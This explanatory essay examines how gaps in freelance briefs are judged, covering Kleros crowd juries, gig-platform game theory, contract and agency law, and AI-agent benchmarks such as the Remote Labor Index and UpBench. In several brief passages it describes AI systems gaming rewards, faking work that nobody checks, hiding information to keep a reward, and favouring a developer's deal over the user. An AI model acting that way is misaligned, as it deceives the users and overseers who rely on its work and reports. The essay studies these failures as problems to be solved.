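| The vote is again 2–1, but the freelancer wins on appeal | −$20 each | +$70 |

*Decentralized Justice in the Era of Blockchain* (Metzger, 2018) describes an earlier version of the rules, in which every juror received the fee and only the stakes changed hands.

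The last row of the table differs because the final appeal determines the payments for every earlier round. Each appeal needs twice as many jurors as the round before, plus one, so the jury grows from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. At $10 per juror, the third appeal would cost $310, more than the price of the website.

### Is there a real freelance case?

The freelance disputes in Kleros' papers are invented. In one, a French entrepreneur rejects a website built by a programmer in Guatemala, and the jury sides with her. The story includes neither the brief nor the jurors' reasons. No real Kleros ruling on a freelance deliverable seems to have been published with its brief, evidence, vote and reasons.

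Such rulings may still exist. Ast and colleagues report more than 1,500 completed disputes and name freelance work as one use of Kleros' escrow. But *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum* puts "curated lists" first among the areas where Kleros has resolved disputes. Jurors in those cases decide whether an item meets a list's criteria, not whether a client got what they wanted.

The closest thing to a freelance marketplace is Kleros' translation service, *Linguo*. *Reviewing translations* explains that a reviewer can challenge a translation by submitting evidence and a deposit, and loses the deposit if the challenge fails. In Kleros' template for these cases, jurors answer one yes-or-no question: "Does the translation comply with the required criteria?" That question would probably be of little help to a client who wanted a playful tone but never asked for one.

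In its general court policy, Kleros asks jurors to follow the "spirit of the dispute" unless the contract or the particular court specifies otherwise. This is the most relevant rule for a brief that leaves something out. It counts against a form that discards every order, but it is less helpful for judging one that stores orders in the control panel.

### Why a platform might go easy on freelancers

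Without real rulings to study, the best-developed comparison between crowd juries and platform staff is theoretical. Lee and Cui (2024), in *Should Gig Platforms Decentralize Dispute Resolution?*, used game theory to work out when a platform should switch to a jury. A 2022 working paper, also called *Should Gig Platforms Decentralize Dispute Resolution?*, gives the details. The players are a platform, a client, a freelancer and, in one version, a crowd of jurors. They move in this order:

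1. The platform sets the fee for opening a dispute.
2. The client offers a price.
3. The freelancer chooses the quality of the work, *q*, at a cost in effort of α*q*². A smaller α means a more skilled freelancer.
4. The client accepts the work and pays, or rejects it.
5. After a rejection, the freelancer gives up or pays the fee for a ruling.
6. The platform or the jury decides who gets the money.

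Whoever judges the work sees its quality with a random error of up to σ in either direction. The platform rules for the freelancer if it sees quality at or above a threshold, *k*. It earns its commission, a share γ of the price *p*, only if the freelancer gets paid, so it gains by lowering the threshold. But setting a threshold different from the industry standard, *y*, damages its reputation, which reduces its payoff by θ(*k* − *y*)². The platform's best threshold is *k* = *y* − γ*p*/(4σθ), which is always below the industry standard.

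For example, suppose the price is $300, the commission is 10%, the industry standard is work worth $300, the error is up to $50 and θ is 0.01. The platform's best threshold is then $285. The lower threshold brings in an extra $4.50 of commission on average and costs $2.25 in reputation. A freelancer whose work is worth $290 wins 55% of the time, compared with 40% under the industry standard.

Jurors earn no commission. In the model, they want to be in the majority because it shares the jurors' entry fees, but they also feel guilty about voting against their own assessment. If they cannot communicate and their assessments vary enough, the only stable outcome is that each juror applies the industry standard. Work worth $290 then has a 40% chance of winning any one juror's vote. The working paper treats this as the chance of winning the case, but the chance of winning a majority of independent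 jurors would be lower, at about 35% with three jurors and close to zero with a very large jury.

### Which jobs suit a jury

A skilled freelancer can avoid disputes by delivering work good enough to win even if the judge makes the largest possible error. With the figures above, the work must be worth $350 if a jury decides and about $333 if the platform does. The client pays what the work is worth, so a jury raises the platform's commission from about $33 to $35. Skilled freelancers can produce the extra quality cheaply, so the platform profits more from them with a jury.

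Less skilled freelancers find the higher standard too demanding, so fewer of them take jobs, and the least skilled of those who remain are less willing to pay for a dispute. The platform does better by keeping control of disputes, ruling leniently and collecting these freelancers' dispute fees.

The working paper also covers jobs that may turn out worthless however hard the freelancer tries. A lenient platform partly protects freelancers from this risk, but a jury does not. The paper therefore recommends juries for standardized tasks, such as house cleaning, and advises caution with creative ones, such as design. But in the published version, Lee and Cui call juries more effective for tasks that involve subjective evaluations, and warn platforms against making jurors' assessments too similar. The earlier advice concerns how predictable the result is, while the later advice concerns how much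 opinions of it differ. It is unclear which applies to a logo, because its quality is both hard to predict and subjective.

The assumption that platforms favour freelancers is also doubtful. The freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed expected platforms to favour clients, and the dispute handlers in Corporaal and Lehdonvirta's study earned no commission. The model also assumes that a platform loses no future business by ruling against a client, but a real platform might want to keep a client who hires often.

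A more basic limit of the model for underspecified tasks is its assumption that everyone already knows the standard. In the model, a freelancer who misunderstands the job produces work of zero quality, and jurors can see that it is bad, apart from random error. The baker's jurors would see a well-made website and a brief that never mentions email, so they would have to decide what the standard was.

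### Judging or guessing?

Kleros relies on the game theorist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. Lesaege and colleagues expect the honest and fair answer to stand out in a dispute, so that jurors who want to match each other will vote for it.

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel (2026) object in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that this rewards jurors for predicting votes rather than deciding who is right. Kleros' own mathematics supports the objection. Lesaege and colleagues prove that, in a planned system where jurors rank the possible verdicts, a juror who cannot affect the final result can do no better than to rank verdicts by their chance of winning.

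In the three-juror example, suppose one juror is convinced that any order form should send emails, but thinks each of the others has a 70% chance of siding with the freelancer because the brief didn't ask for emails. If nobody appeals, voting honestly for the baker earns this juror $1.60 on average, $12 less than the $13.60 from voting for the freelancer.

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argue that many disputes have no focal point, because the two sides would have settled if the answer were obvious. This is slightly overstated, since people also fight clear cases in the hope that the other side won't pay the fee, as the freelancer who faked the form might. But the argument fits well when the brief doesn't cover the disputed point. If nothing in the evidence settles whether the baker was owed emails, jurors have little to go on except what they think other jurors will say.

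Focal points can also differ between people. In a standard example, two strangers must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Lesaege and colleagues say the usual answer is the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon, while Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel think many people would choose Times Square. Even when jurors agree, they may be relying on a shared prejudice or mistake, which Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel call a "phony" focal point.

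A vague brief also weakens the incentive to read the evidence. Lesaege and colleagues calculate a careful juror's average earnings as (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*, where *f* is the fee per juror, *D* the stake at risk, *M* the number of jurors, *p* the chance that careful reading leads to the winning answer, and *e* the cost of the juror's time. With the earlier fee and stake, $6 worth of reading time, and a *p* of 90%, a careful juror earns about $4 on average and a juror who flips a coin loses about $3. If the brief is so vague that *p* is only 60%, the careful juror earns about $2 and the coin-flipper earns $3.40. Doubling the stake to $40 would make coin-flipping unprofitable again, but Kleros sets stakes for a whole court, not for each brief.

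Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel conclude that these votes are not arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under an international convention. Court enforcement matters less when a smart contract already holds the money. In a Mexican tenancy dispute in 2020, a human arbitrator turned a Kleros verdict into a formal award. A court declared it binding, but the losing side had not objected, so the case didn't test whether the votes themselves count as awards.

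### Kleros' reply

Kleros had answered similar criticism before the Oxford commentary appeared. In *Kleros: Gaming in justice – Kleros response*, Sharma, a member of the cooperative behind the service, replies to a 2022 blog post by Jinzhe Tan. Sharma argues that jurors weigh evidence under written court policies much as judges do, and that these policies give them a common basis for their votes. Anyone who thinks a jury got it wrong can appeal to a larger one. Sharma also accuses critics of comparing Kleros with an ideal court, when real judges and arbitrators have biases and financial interests.

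The point about policies is convincing when a policy covers the disputed question. If a website court had a rule that order forms must notify the owner, jurors could apply it and expect other jurors to do the same. The rule would, in effect, fill the gap in the baker's brief in advance. Without such a rule, an appeal only adds more people who have to guess.

Sharma adds that jurors can publish their analyses and debate cases in chat groups. This might alert the other jurors to a fault that one of them found in the website's code, but it also makes their votes less independent. Lee and Cui's favourable result for juries requires that jurors do not communicate.

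Sharma is right that critics have not shown that Kleros produces unjust verdicts. At the time, 779 jurors had resolved 1,365 disputes, but those totals don't measure whether the verdicts were right. Tan proposed comparing ordinary juries with juries whose members are paid to agree with each other, and Sharma welcomed the idea. For freelance work, such a test should include briefs with a deliberate gap and a record, made before anyone saw the deliverable, of what the client wanted.

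### When every judge has the same gap

Paying jurors for agreement makes the problem worse, but the problem would exist even if every juror voted honestly. Suppose the baker expected emails, but nine in ten people who read the brief conclude that it didn't require them. A majority of three independent jurors will side with the freelancer 97% of the time, and a majority of seven will do so 99.7% of the time. Adding jurors cancels out individual carelessness, but it doesn't add the missing evidence of what the baker expected.

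A panel of AI models that grades a deliverable against the client's brief can also agree and still be wrong about what the client meant, if the models all see the same incomplete brief. Their agreement could be even less informative than that of human jurors if similar training has given them similar assumptions. A better check is to ask the client directly what they meant and compare the models' verdicts with the answer, preferably before a payment is in dispute.

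Agreement among jurors is better evidence of how people usually understand a brief. Ast and colleagues suggest that courts could ask crowd juries to interpret deliberately loose terms, such as "adequate" quality. If most people who order or build websites assume that an order form sends emails, a jury of such people could establish that without knowing what the baker intended.

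## Incomplete contracts and the law on filling gaps

Judges also have to decide what a contract requires when its wording doesn't cover the disputed point, and they too consider what people usually expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems need a similar way of filling gaps. The argument has three premises:

1. People can almost never write a contract that covers every situation.
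2. The goals that developers give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons.
3. Incomplete contracts between people still work, because law, custom and the threat of disapproval supply what the parties left out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to draw on outside norms too, since more careful drafting cannot close every gap.

They focus mainly on reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. A client's instruction to an AI agent is different because the agent has already learned habits in training that may fill some of the gaps. But the client still faces the problem of listing every case. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that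 a complete contract with a language model would have to define the right action and reward for every possible input and output.

### Why the gaps are there

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards. The baker's website illustrates most of them.

| Reason for the gap | In the baker's brief | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
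| Nobody thought of it | The baker never imagined a form that doesn't send emails | Developers miss a side effect |
| Thinking and writing take time | The baker has cakes to make | Design and engineering cost money |
| Nobody can check or define it | "Make it feel welcoming" | No known training method can teach it |
| The parties plan to decide later | "We'll pick colours when I see a draft" | Developers plan to revise the reward |
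| One side gains from the gap | The freelancer notices it and plans to charge extra | An advanced system hides information to keep its present reward |

The first two rows apply well to AI agents, and the freelance evidence supports them. Most of the Mechanical Turk clients in Wu and Quinn's study did not explain what would lead them to reject work. The last row is the weakest because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that machines don't bargain with their designers as people bargain over contracts, and the example of a system protecting its reward is speculative.

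Some gaps are also sensible. A client who waits for a draft before choosing colours makes a better choice with less effort. Clients also cannot eliminate gaps by leaving the worker no discretion. Sitkoff (2013) notes in a discussion of fiduciary law that it is almost never feasible to give instructions even for every contingency one foresees.

### A vase in the way

The third premise is the most important, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate it with a robot that moves boxes across a room. The robot learned its route in an empty room and is rewarded only for moving boxes. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, whereas a person working under an equally short contract would walk around it.

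The person knows that the contract has implied terms, obligations that nobody wrote down but a court or community would recognise. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. A fixed rule such as "never break vases" would work less well, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn.

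This requires knowing the norm and caring about it, two abilities that people usually have together. Language models have made knowing the norm much less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that these models learn from large amounts of text about everyday tasks, and that later training makes them better at inferring what a request left out. A current AI agent would very probably "know" that a bakery wants to receive its orders.

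The second ability is harder to copy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties such as damages and lost business seem difficult to apply to AI. They propose instead an artificial conscience, which gives the system a negative reward whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. This reward could also have gaps. A system that learns to avoid blame might still fake the baker's order form if it predicts that nobody will check the inbox.

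### When paying for one task spoils another

The baker could try to fill the gap by paying extra for whatever matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this can make the work worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such a bonus would make builders rush at the expense of attention to detail, which homeowners cannot easily measure.

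For example, suppose the baker can count finished pages but can't tell how carefully the freelancer has tested them. The freelancer is willing to work ten hours for a fixed fee and to divide them between pages and testing as the baker likes. The site is worth $60 × √(hours on pages × hours on testing), so an untested site is worth nothing.

| Payment | Hours on pages | Hours on testing | Value of the site |
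|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 5 | 5 | $300 |
| Fixed fee plus a bonus per page | 12 | 0 | $0 |

The bonus leads the freelancer to work two extra hours, but an hour of testing now costs the freelancer money, so all twelve hours go into pages. In this version of the model, even a tiny bonus shifts all the work to pages, because the freelancer otherwise has no preference between the two tasks.

Real freelancers take some pride in work that nobody measures, so the shift would usually be partial. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula covers partial shifts. If luck doesn't affect the measured result, the best bonus for an hour on the measured task is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour on pages is worth $30, an hour of testing is worth $40, and each extra hour on pages displaces half an hour of testing. The best bonus is then $30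 − $20 = $10. If each extra hour displaces a full hour of testing, the formula gives $30 − $40 = −$10, so the baker should offer no bonus.

Another solution is to reward the final result. If the baker paid a small commission on online cake orders, the freelancer would have a reason to make sure they arrived. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something similar for AI, such as training a photo-tagging system partly on how its tags affect the whole social network. They also note that a developer may think a robot told to "get coffee" has one task when it has two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Rewarding only the coffee could make the robot worse at avoiding harm.

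This warning applies to AI training better than the remedy of a fixed fee does. A freelancer on a fixed fee still works out of habit, interest or professional pride, but an AI system that received the same reward whatever it did would learn nothing from that reward. Developers can weaken the reward for an easily measured result, but another part of the training has to produce the careful behaviour.

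### The letter and the spirit of a deal

People may also do less than they could because they feel cheated. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) distinguish perfunctory performance, which satisfies the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which satisfies its spirit. Courts can enforce only perfunctory performance. In their model, people willingly provide consummate performance if they get what they feel entitled to. Otherwise they hold some of it back, which Hart and Moore call shading. A contract that allows several outcomes can lead to shading because each side tends to feel entitled to the outcome that is best for itself.

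Suppose the baker asks for email delivery halfway through the job. It is worth $100 to the baker and costs the freelancer almost nothing, but they never agreed on a price for extras. The baker hopes to get it free, the freelancer hopes for $100, and they settle on $40. Each then imposes a loss on the other equal to a fixed share of their own shortfall, say 30%. The freelancer, who got $60 less than hoped, withholds help worth $18, perhaps by refusing to explain how the site works. The baker, who paid $40 more than hoped, costs the freelancer $12 by paying late or quibbling. Together they lose $30 of the $100. At a price of $80, the total loss would still be $30, with the baker losing $6 and the freelancer $24.

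If they had fixed the price of extras before the baker hired anyone, neither would have expected more, and nothing would be lost. But a fixed price can block a worthwhile change if the work turns out to cost more than the agreed price.

Hart and Moore acknowledged that no existing experiment supported their exact assumptions. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder then ran one in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011) and found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. According to the working paper (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2008), people mainly resented outcomes that the contract left open, and competition before the deal made its terms seem legitimate. Clients therefore have a second reason to write fuller briefs, which prevent resentment as well as misunderstanding. The second reason probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no obvious sense of entitlement.

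### The wrong brand of pipe

Courts have had to decide how much it matters when work departs from the letter of a contract. The best-known American example is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. According to the opinions in Open Casebook's *Breach and Damages*, a builder put up a country house for more than $77,000 under a contract that required plumbing pipe "of Reading manufacture". Nine months after work stopped, the owner, who had moved in, learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. The owner's architect told the builder to replace it, which would have meant demolishing parts of the finished house. The builder refused and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46.

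The builder won by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, accepted that the subcontractor had made an honest mistake and that the pipes seemed to differ only in the name stamped on them. The owner could deduct the loss in the house's value, which was little or nothing, but could not withhold the whole payment. To apply this rule, which lawyers call substantial performance, a court weighs the purpose of the requirement, the reason for the departure, and how harsh it would be to insist on the exact wording.

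Judge McLaughlin emphasised in his dissent that at most 1,000 of the 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe had come from Reading, and that nobody had checked the later deliveries. He argued that the owner had asked for Reading pipe and was entitled to it, even if the preference was "a mere whim". In *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), a brief refusal to rehear the case, the New York Court of Appeals confirmed that the promise about the pipe was still binding, but limited the owner's remedy for a trivial and innocent breach to damages.

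In the ruling, Cardozo explicitly said that workers may not replace what the client asked for with something they consider just as good, and he offered no leniency for deliberate breaches. An AI agent that is told to use one payment service and uses another without saying so would therefore have a weak claim to leniency, even if the other service works equally well.

The faked order form matches the wording but defeats its purpose, the reverse of what the builder did in the pipe case. Substantial performance can't help that freelancer, because Cardozo allowed no departure that frustrates the purpose of a contract. The doctrine also doesn't help the baker much with the form that stores orders in the control panel, because it excuses small breaches and doesn't create new duties. The baker would have to argue for an implied term that orders arrive by email, and a court would probably ask what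 web designers normally do.

### Goods, taste and the client's satisfaction

Courts have traditionally been stricter about goods. In *Bowes v. Shand*, an English case from 1877 about a shipment of rice, Lord Cairns reasoned that merchants do not include contract terms they consider unimportant. A buyer could therefore reject goods shipped in the wrong month without showing that the date made any difference. Cardozo gave a practical reason for treating buildings differently, which is that a builder can't take back installed plumbing the way a seller can take back defective goods.

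A website falls between the two. The freelancer can't sell the baker's site to anyone else, which favours leniency. But correcting an email address takes far less work than tearing down walls, so insisting on the exact brief is rarely harsh. That applies even more to AI agents, which can often redo work in minutes. Someone judging an agent's deliverable can reasonably demand that the agent fix every departure from the instructions, as long as they also check that the deliverable serves its purpose.

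Some contracts make payment depend on the client's satisfaction. If the work is functional, such as an order form, American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied with it. If the work is a matter of taste, such as a portrait, the client's honest dislike is usually enough to refuse it. But honesty is hard to verify. Hart and Moore note that a buyer who has promised a bonus for excellent work can save money by denying that the work was excellent.

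A contract can also leave the decision to an expert. In the pipe case, the final payment depended on a certificate from the owner's architect. The architect refused to give it, but the builder still won. These distinctions suggest that a rubric or an outside expert could judge whether a form built by an AI agent works, but only the client can say whether a logo appeals to them.

### What an agent may assume

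The rules on completion apply after the work is done, while agency law also guides people as they work. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The baker's freelancer sells a finished website and is probably not an agent in this sense. An AI agent that books flights or buys groceries for a user comes much closer to doing a legal agent's work.

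Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), lets an agent do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell the principal's house.

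Under this rule, a person acting as the baker's agent who knew the baker had stopped reading the general inbox could not use the top address on the menu and then defend that choice by citing the brief. An agent who noticed both addresses but didn't know which one the baker read would have good reason to ask.

Cases are harder when an ordinary task comes with contract terms attached. In one of the casebook's exercises, an agent hired to buy gaming books cannot also sign away the principal's right to sue the seller over childhood bullying. But the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case in which the court held homeowners to terms printed on packages of roof shingles because their roofers had opened the packages. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" on a shopping site also raises the question of whether its user is bound by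 the terms.

### Do these rules work for AI agents?

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot currently be an agent in the legal sense because it is a tool of whoever uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes that comment and uses agency law only to analyse the problem. It warns that pay, monitoring and punishment, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on AI.

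Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells a human agent to send a document overnight for up to $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if the cheaper service seems unreliable, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user bears the extra cost unless the law or a contract shifts it to the developer. The threat of liability can therefore make an AI agent careful only if it gives the developer a reason to train it to be careful.

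Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which raises a problem for AI agents that didn't arise with the baker's brief. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, but picks the more expensive offer because its developer has a deal with that seller. Both prices satisfy the instruction, and the user may never learn about the cheaper one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agency law also concerns third parties, who may need to know whom an agent represents.

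Another objection is that courts fill gaps from shared practice, which an AI agent may not know. Language models have learned much about general practice, so the objection is now strongest for facts about a particular client. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. An agent may know that people usually want a good price but not whether a given household would rather go without eggs during a shortage.

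The four-to-three vote on the pipe shows that even people who share a practice can disagree about what it requires. AI systems have the same difficulty with broad principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that telling a model to be "helpful" or "fair" leaves the model to interpret those words, and proposes drawing better methods from legal theory. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that different models may apply the same principles differently. Its remedy resembles the canons of construction, the standard rules judges use to interpret statutes. Such rules could make models more consistent, but, as with Kleros' jurors, agreement among them would not show whether the baker expected emails.

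Only the client can settle that. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes seeking clarification "where necessary" among the duties that AI assistants should take from agency law. That wording leaves open how an agent should recognise necessary questions. Counting an agent's questions would be a poor test of whether it recognises them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might reveal how well its goals match the user's, but note that a system could exploit such a test by asking only where it expects agreement. An agent would score well on the count if it asked the baker five questions about colours and none about where the orders should go.

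## AI agents tested on completed freelance jobs

Researchers have tested AI agents on freelance jobs that people had already finished, mostly for paying clients. The original client takes no part in these tests, so the researchers need another way to decide whether an agent's deliverable is acceptable. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the work of a professional who did the same job. For Upwork's Human+Agent Productivity Index, an expert freelancer turns the job post into a list of criteria (a rubric), and an expert checks the deliverable against it.

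### What would a reasonable client accept?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects assembled for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The researchers bought most of them as work samples from freelancers on Upwork, for $41 on average. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web games. The median project had originally taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each comes with a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. All but ten are private so that developers can't train models on them.

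The agent gets the brief, the files, a list of formats that the evaluators can open, and an instruction not to ask any questions. Judging its deliverable takes four steps:

1. An evaluator reads the brief and studies the professional's deliverable.
2. The evaluator then examines the agent's deliverable, and may stop at the first flaw that makes it unusable.
3. The evaluator chooses one of three verdicts. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would reject it; it is as good, and such a client would accept it; or it is better.
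4. Other evaluators repeat these steps independently, and the majority of three decides.

The index's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. If the professional's work has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar ones in the agent's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but gave it up because a deliverable could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, especially in design. The professional's deliverable also gives evaluators an example of work that met the same brief, which Kleros' jurors usually lack.

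Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the agents' work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure therefore doesn't show that evaluators would accept the same few deliverables.

The researchers rechecked every acceptance for errors. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects for wrong rejections and found none, but with a sample that small, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong. That is more than twice the best score at the time. When evaluators compared two agents' deliverables with each other, a question with less one-sided answers, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

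### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The best score has risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Manus is an agent product, and the other three are models from the AI company Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the first three scores. The latest score, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects, comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which cites Anthropic's published comparisons. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, had previously listed Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%.

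In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The later figure of 15.8% equals 38 of 240 projects, so evaluators probably accepted 3 of those 22.

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to changes in how the agents were run. In 2025, agents had an hour per project by default, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By mid-2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

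The extra time and software alone probably explain only a small part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored about 4% after the evaluators extended the time limit and installed more programs. Nobody has published a test of how much the second agent contributes.

Longer projects were no harder for the agents. On vWorker, a tenfold rise in price doubled the odds that a project between people would fail. In the Remote Labor Index, where price and working time rise together, the newer agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. A client therefore can't assume that an agent will succeed at a job because it is small.

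### How the agents of 2025 failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four groups.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete or malformed work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
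| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

A deliverable could belong to several groups, and the shares add up to 113.7%. If each deliverable had at least one problem, at most 13.7% had more than one.

These figures describe six agents from 2025, and the mix of faults has probably changed since then. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 examples contain subtler faults. In one, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone looked rounded and carelessly made, and a client would still have rejected the design.

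Like the categories for cancelled projects on vWorker, the four groups describe what was wrong with the result but not the cause, and none of them is for misunderstanding the client. The 8-second video broke a stated requirement, so a more detailed brief would have helped little. Poor quality is closer to breaking an implicit requirement, since few clients think to write that drawings should not look like a child's. But an agent may know this and lack the skill to draw better.

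Misunderstandings should also be rare in this test, because the researchers required each brief and its files to contain everything needed for the job, and asked the freelancers for clarifications and missing material. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, so some briefs may include answers that the client gave only partway through, although the researchers tried to keep the client's original phrasing.

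### Upwork's simpler jobs

Upwork's index consists of 322 fixed-price, single-milestone jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Nine in ten had a budget between $10 and $200. Upwork says it chose simple, well-defined jobs to give agents a reasonable chance of success, and left out the complex or open-ended jobs that make up most work on its site.

In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an expert in the field first checks that a freelancer could do the job without substantial follow-up questions. The expert then writes 5 to 20 criteria and labels each as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Each criterion should take no more than a minute or two to check. Experts then mark the agent's deliverable as passing or failing each criterion, and can skip any they cannot assess.

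An agent completes a job if the deliverable passes every critical and important criterion. Upwork's public page defines completion more strictly, as passing every criterion. The rubric score is a second measure that gives partial credit for near misses by counting the share of criteria passed.

If the deliverable fails, the expert comments on each criterion and the agent tries again. After the first round of feedback, completion rates rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% to 33.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. The table gives the results by field for two of them.

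| Field | Claude Sonnet 4, first attempt | Claude Sonnet 4, after feedback | GPT-5, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 68% | 84% | 53% |
| Data science | 64% | 93% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 60% | 30% |
| Writing | 51% | 61% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 47% | 7% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% | 21% |
| Administrative support | 21% | 27% | 6% |
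| Translation | 17% | 33% | 8% |

Gemini did best in software, at 58%, and worst in writing, at 4%. The set-up partly explains the differences between fields. The agents had no web access, but many of the sales jobs required lists of business contacts, and one of the published jobs requires data from a website. An agent that cannot open the website will fail however clear the brief is. Some fields also had few jobs, with 14 in data science and 12 in translation.

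#### What did the feedback add?

Upwork advertises that human help raised completion rates "by up to 70%", a relative increase that matches GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points. Upwork has a commercial interest in the result, because it earns money when clients hire freelancers. The researchers work for the company, the experts were freelancers from its marketplace, and the page announcing the index ends with a form to join a waiting list. The figures may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look closely at the comparison behind them.

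Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group in which agents retried the same failed jobs without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. The Remote Labor Index gives this suspicion some support, since criticism from another AI agent improved the work there without any human help. To measure what the freelancers contributed, Upwork would have to compare second attempts made without comments, with an AI agent's comments and with an expert's comments.

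### Who wrote the requirements?

Upwork has published five of the jobs with their full rubrics. In one, a client supplied a spreadsheet of mobile apps and asked for two to four sales contacts at each company headquartered in the United States. The expert's rubric includes the client's requests and adds new ones.

| Criterion | Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Only apps with US headquarters | Critical | The client |
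| Two to four contacts per app, with a note if fewer exist | Critical | The client, but the expert added the note |
| Columns for names, email, position, websites and profiles | Critical | The client |
| Emails in a valid format, and links that lead to the right profiles | Important | The client wanted emails and links, and the expert added the checks |
| No duplicates | Important | The expert |
| A summary tab that counts apps and contacts | Important | The expert |
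| A frozen header row and uniform web addresses | Important | The expert |

The client would probably recognise some of the additions, such as having no duplicate contacts, as implicit requirements. The summary tab is harder to justify, because an agent could deliver a perfect list and still fail the job for omitting a tab the client never mentioned.

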